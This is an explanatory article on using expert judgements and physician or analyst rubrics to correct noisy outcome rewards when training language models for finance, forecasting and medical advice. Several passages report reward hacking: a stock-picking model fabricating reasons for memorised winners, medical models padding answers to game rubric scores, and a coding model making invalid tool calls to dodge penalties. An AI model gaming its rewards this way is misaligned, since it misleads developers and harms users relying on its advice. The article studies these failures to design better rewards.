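A developer can subtract the surprise contract from the chipmaker's return only by estimating how likely the contract was. An expert can instead judge the recommendation before anyone knows what happened, so luck can't affect the judgement. Experts can also notice errors that most users would miss. *Expert anchoring* means using judgements by qualified people, or *rubrics* (scoring checklists) that they wrote, to correct or limit what a model learns from ratings and results. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so most of the recent experiments use a language model to apply written criteria in the expert's place.

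### How many results is one expert worth?

Suppose an expert estimates the value of some advice, with a bias of b and a random error whose standard deviation is s_e. The estimate's average squared error is b² + s_e². If single results have a standard deviation of s_o and no bias, the average of n independent results has a squared error of s_o²/n. The results become more accurate than the expert when

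n > s_o² / (b² + s_e²)

For a fund with a tracking error of 10% a year, s_o is 10 percentage points. If b and s_e are both 1 point, the expert is more accurate than the results until there are more than 50 years of them. More users can't make up for the missing years, because their luck overlaps. In the earlier example, a million investors supplied only 20 independent results, so one expert's opinion would still be more accurate. But if s_o were 2 points, three results would be enough to be more accurate than the expert.

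Asking a panel of experts reduces random error but not any bias the experts share. In the fund example, even a very large panel would only raise the threshold from 50 years to 100.

Users' average rating may never become as accurate as the expert's judgement, because users are biased too. If they overrate some advice by the equivalent of 2 points, the squared error of their average rating can't fall below 4 however many people respond, compared with 2 for the expert.

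A physician who marks every answer harshly is less of a problem than one who prefers confident wording, because only the second physician's bias favours some answers over others.

### Checking a stock picker's reasoning

A *process reward* is given for the quality of the research and reasoning, regardless of the result. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes such rewards as often the main signal in medicine and finance, where results arrive late or have many causes.

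Sun and colleagues combined a process score with market returns in Trade-R1, their system for picking Chinese shares. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads about 30,000 tokens of news and market data, then explains its choices. A search step finds the passages most relevant to the chosen shares, and a second language model scores whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the passages support the decision. The consistency score, s, is the average of these three scores and runs from 0 to 1.

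The reward starts from r, the return over the next ten days relative to the market, after trading costs:

reward = r × (0.5 + s) if r is positive

reward = r × (2 − s) if r is zero or negative

A 6% gain therefore earns 9 points with perfect consistency and 3 with none. A 6% loss loses 6 points with perfect consistency and 12 with none. Gains and losses need different factors because multiplying every return by s would let the model shrink its losses by reasoning badly. When the researchers tried this, consistency averaged 0.711 on profitable decisions and 0.578 on losing ones. They also tested a simple sum, r + 2s.

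They trained the models on Chinese data up to June 2025 and tested them on both Chinese and US shares over the next four months. Figures for the trained models are averages of five training runs:

| Reward used in training | Return, China | Consistency, China | Return, US | Consistency, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6% | 0.897 | 16.9% | 0.774 |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.437 | 12.6% | 0.659 |
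| Sum of return and consistency | 39.4% | 0.956 | 11.4% | 0.758 |
| Return multiplied by the factors above | 37.8% | 0.974 | 15.3% | 0.777 |

The clearest finding is that training on returns alone damaged the model. Consistency in China fell from 0.897 to 0.437, and the hallucination rate rose from 2% to 23%. Returns rose at the same time, so a developer who watched only profits would have seen an improvement. Sun and colleagues think the model memorised which shares had done well during training and made up reasons for choosing them.

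The evidence for the remedy is weaker. The models in the last two rows were trained partly for consistency, so their high consistency scores mainly show that they learned what was rewarded. The process score made almost no difference to returns in China (37.8% compared with 37.6%). On the US market, the untrained model earned 1.6 points more than the best trained one, but that gap is well within each model's spread of about 4 points between runs.

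Even that spread leaves out most of the luck, because every run covered the same four months, which contain only about eight separate ten-day periods. In both countries, the market index had a higher Sharpe ratio than any of the trained models.

The reward formula may also encourage risk. With perfect consistency, gains count one and a half times and losses only once, so a share with no edge and luck of 6% would earn an average reward of about 1.2 points, more than twice what the good chipmaker tip is worth. Gains and losses count equally when the consistency score s is 0.75. Above that score, more volatile shares earn higher average rewards. In China, the model trained this way had a larger fall from its peak than the one trained on returns alone (12.0% compared with 10.9%), but the model trained on the simple sum, which has no such incentive, fell just as far. Trade-R1 also keeps GRPO's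 division by the standard deviation, which can further distort the size of gains and losses.

A model can be consistent and still show poor judgement. For example, it can quote the news accurately, reason from it correctly and recommend a share whose price already reflects that news. If the share then rises by luck, the reward multiplies the gain by nearly one and a half.

### Scoring forecasts without knowing the result

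*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) leaves results out of the reward. The model searches the web and, whenever it finishes a line of enquiry, records its evidence and current probabilities in a notebook. A language model then scores that stretch of work using a rubric called SEIPH, which stands for search, evidence, inference, probability and history (the state of the notebook). Each heading has three criteria worth up to 2 points, and the total is scaled to between 0 and 1.

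The judge doesn't know the outcome and is instructed not to make its own forecast. A fabricated fact, a distorted notebook, or research on the wrong event or date results in a score of −1, however good the rest of the work is.

One of their examples shows the kind of mistake a judge can find this way. A forecaster gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's share price would reach $188 in a certain week, because it had found a report of a daily high of $189.33. It later read that only prices after the market's creation counted, so the high might not qualify, and it cut the probability to 45%. The 98% was already a mistake before the answer turned out to be no.

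The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 680 questions and tested it on events in August and September 2026. The best version had a Brier loss of 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, and 0.147 on 126 questions from Polymarket. GPT-5.5 had losses of 0.184 and 0.205. Polymarket bettors still did better, with a loss of 0.134.

The rubric accounts for only part of the improvement. A version that had learned to use the notebook by imitating examples had a loss of 0.192 on ForecastBench. Rubric training reduced this to 0.151 with PPO and 0.176 with GRPO. Without the notebook, when the judge gave a single score for the whole search, PPO barely changed the loss (0.198 before training, 0.197 after).

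Chai and colleagues didn't train the same model on outcomes, so their experiment can't show whether the rubric is a better reward than the Brier score. AlphaBet and the other outcome-trained forecasters answered different questions, so their results aren't directly comparable. The rubric also gives credit for basing a probability on a market price, and the models could look prices up, so some of the improvement may come from learning to use betting markets' estimates.

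In theory, a good enough rubric could remove luck from training without changing what the model learns. Chai and colleagues prove that if each score equals the change in the expected final reward, updates become less noisy but keep the same average. Such a score would be like the skill term in Pan and Schölkopf's method. But the criteria award points for good research habits, and a habit may change the expected reward by more or less than the points it earns.

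### Flawed reasoning behind correct forecasts

To find out how often bad reasoning leads to a good result, Chai and colleagues collected 150 forecasts by leading models on 30 Polymarket questions and checked the errors by hand. The errors included overstated evidence and probabilities changed without good reason. Forecasts with errors picked the right outcome about as often as forecasts without them.

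Chai and colleagues conclude that results hide errors, so a model trained on results could learn to reason badly. But the same finding could mean that these errors matter little, in which case training a model to avoid them would make its research tidier without improving its forecasts. The lower Brier losses after rubric training are evidence against this second reading, though the access to market prices makes them hard to interpret.

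The comparison was also too small to show reliably whether errors made the forecasts less accurate. If errors reduced accuracy from 75% to 65%, a study would need about 325 independent forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Chai and colleagues had 150 in total, on only 30 separate events. They counted only whether each forecast favoured the right outcome, so an error that turned a 70% forecast into a 95% one would not have changed the measured accuracy.

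In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) found a link between good reasoning and good results. They had models forecast past events using only articles published before a chosen date. Among forecasts that included a diagram of causes, the correct ones cited more relevant sources and identified more of the key events than the incorrect ones.

However, the researchers' system chose the key events and relevant sources after the outcome was known. A model that expects the wrong outcome will naturally cite different events, so its reasoning looks worse in hindsight even if it was sensible at the time. The measure therefore partly creates the link, much as outcome bias does. Drawing the diagram also didn't help the models choose the right answer. Models that could search were right 68.8% of the time without it and 64.4% with it.

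### Physicians' checklists

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical chatbots, scores answers against rubrics written by physicians. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. One criterion might be whether the answer clearly tells the user to get emergency care. Graders can score this without waiting to see whether a patient recovers.

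Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physicians' judgements of whether an answer met a particular criterion. Physicians agreed more often than they would have by chance, but they still disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged 77% of criteria to be met, and two physicians choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

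Differences in how harshly physicians judged accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. About 82% was specific to the case or had no identifiable cause, so replacing a few unusual physicians would change little. Asking several physicians about each answer would help more.

Physicians disagreed about as often when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself (13.4% of cases) as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%). They disagreed more often, in 28.0% of cases, when the conversation left out important information or was ambiguous. Physicians can therefore agree on whether an answer handled an uncertain illness well, even if nobody can predict how the patient will do, though they could all be wrong in the same way.

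Developers can try to reduce disagreement by choosing the clearest criteria. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on health conversations from the part of HealthBench where physicians agreed most, including on when to refer someone to emergency care.

A rubric that is useful for evaluating a model can still be a poor reward for training one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics from a largely automated collection. When a panel of three leading models judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

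These rubrics put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should include, and less than 9% on being correct or avoiding faults. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than every way an answer could go wrong. HealthBench's rubrics, written by physicians, have the same weakness to a lesser degree, with 76% of the weight on things to include.

The model that applies the rubric also matters. During medical training, the share of newly earned points that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one.

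### Getting more from scarce experts

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how well a model can be trained with a small amount of expert feedback. A proxy model first learns to imitate the expert's judgements, then supplies the rewards for training. As the trained model changes, it starts to exploit the proxy's mistakes. The developer therefore collects new expert judgements on the trained model's latest answers, updates the proxy and continues training.

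They tried this on short stories written by Qwen3-8B and research plans written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The "expert" was a stronger Claude model in both cases, which let them compare the method with training on the expert's scores throughout. They measured how much of the improvement from that direct training each method achieved:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model with no expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
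| Expert feedback added to the cheap model's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Cheap model retrained on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Direct training took roughly 100,000 judgements. If a physician needed ten minutes for each, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours. A tenth as many judgements would still take about 1,700 hours, which is expensive but possible for a large company.

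Written explanations were more useful than scores. In the story task, a cheap model trained only on the expert's comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. When the cheap model learned only to predict the scores, training began to exploit its mistakes within 200 steps of every update. Unlike a score of 40 out of 100, a comment such as "this ignores the risk of the contract falling through" gives the cheap model a reason it can apply to other tips.

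Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and neither task involved luck or human experts. Their method also can't correct the expert's bias, because the model that learns from the expert copies it.

### Experts who learned from luck

Financial experts may have learned from the same lucky results as the models they would correct. Kahneman and Klein doubt that stock pickers have cues reliable enough to develop real skill, however sure they feel. Asking stock pickers which tips will make money could therefore just add another unreliable signal.

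Where luck dominates, an expert can also be more accurate than the results but less accurate than someone who assumes that every fund is average. By Fama and French's estimate of how much true skill varies, that assumption would typically be wrong by only about 1.25 points a year. The expert in the opening example was more accurate than any record shorter than 50 years, but would typically be wrong by 1.41 points. Moving the expert's estimates towards the average would recover some useful information, provided the expert had any skill at all.

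Developers can avoid much of this problem by asking experts questions that don't require them to predict the market. Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not others. An analyst who can't pick winning shares can still check whether the chipmaker's reported sales match its accounts.

Analysts can also compare a forecast with base rates. Even if the chipmaker tip is good, the share will gain 8% or more only about one time in nine. An answer that presents an 8% rise as the likely result is therefore overconfident, whatever the share does next.

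Experts can also check the size of an investment in advance. Advice A from the earlier example usually gains 1 unit but occasionally loses 20. If each unit is 5% of a user's savings, one bad result wipes out all of their savings. An expert could find that risk by reading the terms of the investment.

In medicine, experts can check for contraindications, which are reasons a particular patient shouldn't have a treatment. For example, the painkiller ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take blood thinners such as warfarin. If an AI recommended ibuprofen to people on warfarin, most of those who took both for a few days would probably come to no obvious harm. Ratings and recorded recoveries would therefore rarely reveal the mistake, but a pharmacist would see it immediately.

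In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) show how to examine investment advice without using returns. They gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles, asked for portfolios made from 20 products, and measured which profile details best predicted the recommendations. For most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income had very little influence.

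Legal standards require advisers to consider a client's wider circumstances, including age, income, when they will need the money and how much cash they must keep available. Ross and Lo could therefore identify a fault without claiming to know the right portfolio for anyone. But their method finds faults across many recommendations, so it can't show whether a particular client got bad advice.

Checks like these can rule out bad advice, but they can't identify the best of what remains. Ten share tips could all be factually accurate, realistic and suited to the client, and still differ in value. Telling them apart would require results, or an expert with proven skill at forecasting.

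### A sum, a gate or a veto

A developer who has both expert judgements and results can combine them in several ways. A weighted sum adds the two scores. Under a gate, the expert score determines how much the result counts. A veto gives certain errors a fixed penalty that nothing else can offset.

Suppose one answer is well reasoned, with a process score of 0.9, but its share falls 6%. Another answer contains a fabricated fact and has a process score of 0.3, but its share rises 9%. The last column shows how far ahead the sound answer would be on average if neither share had an edge and luck had a standard deviation of 6%:

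| Reward | Sound but unlucky | Fabricated but lucky | Average lead of the sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: r + 10s | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Simple gate: r if s is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Trade-R1's factors | −6.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Weighted sum with a veto: −20 for fabrication | 3 | −20 | 29 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong answer higher here, but it favours the sound one on average, so it can work with enough independent results. The simple gate does not discourage fabrication. When a loss is likely, the model can even get a higher reward by failing the check, much as Cursor's coding model avoided penalties by making invalid tool calls. Trade-R1's factors prevent this by making losses count more when the reasoning is bad, but a lucky gain can still outweigh a fabricated fact. Only the veto ranks both answers correctly after a single result.

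Where results are reliable, a gate can work in the other direction, with results controlling how judgements affect training. *VeriGate* (2026) does this for tasks where a program can check the final answer, because the result is then more trustworthy than a model's scores for individual steps.

The choice also matters within a rubric, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage measured how many of the points specific to each conversation an answer included. Appropriateness measured whether it met general criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. A language model did the scoring:

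| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with vetoes | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Because the score was a weighted sum, the model could make up for missing the most important point by adding easier ones. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

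The researchers saw this incentive before training, when they edited the untrained model's answers. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice reduced it by only 0.9.

They then sorted the criteria for each conversation into a few groups. An answer got credit for a group only if it met every criterion and avoided a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test now lowered the score by 5.8 points, whereas before it had raised it by 0.3. Grouping the original criteria without adding the failures recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Even with the full method, the model ended well below where it started.

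Requiring an answer to meet every criterion can leave a model with few successes to learn from. If it meets each of five criteria half the time, independently, only about 3% of its answers will meet all five. A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge often takes surprising but true claims for fabrications, the model will learn to avoid such claims. Vetoes are therefore best kept for serious errors that experts can recognise reliably, such as an invented sales figure or a dangerous combination of drugs.

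Experts can also veto a whole model, as OpenAI promised to let them do after the GPT-4o failure.

For advice that passes the veto, a developer could weight the expert's estimate and the average result according to their accuracy. If their errors are independent, the best weight on the results is

n / (n + n*)

where n* is the number of results at which they become as accurate as the expert. In the fund example, n* is 50, so the results would get 9% of the weight after 5 years, half after 50 and 90% after 450. After 50 years, the combined estimate would have half the squared error of either one alone. The 20 independent results from a million investors would get 29% of the weight and the expert 71%.
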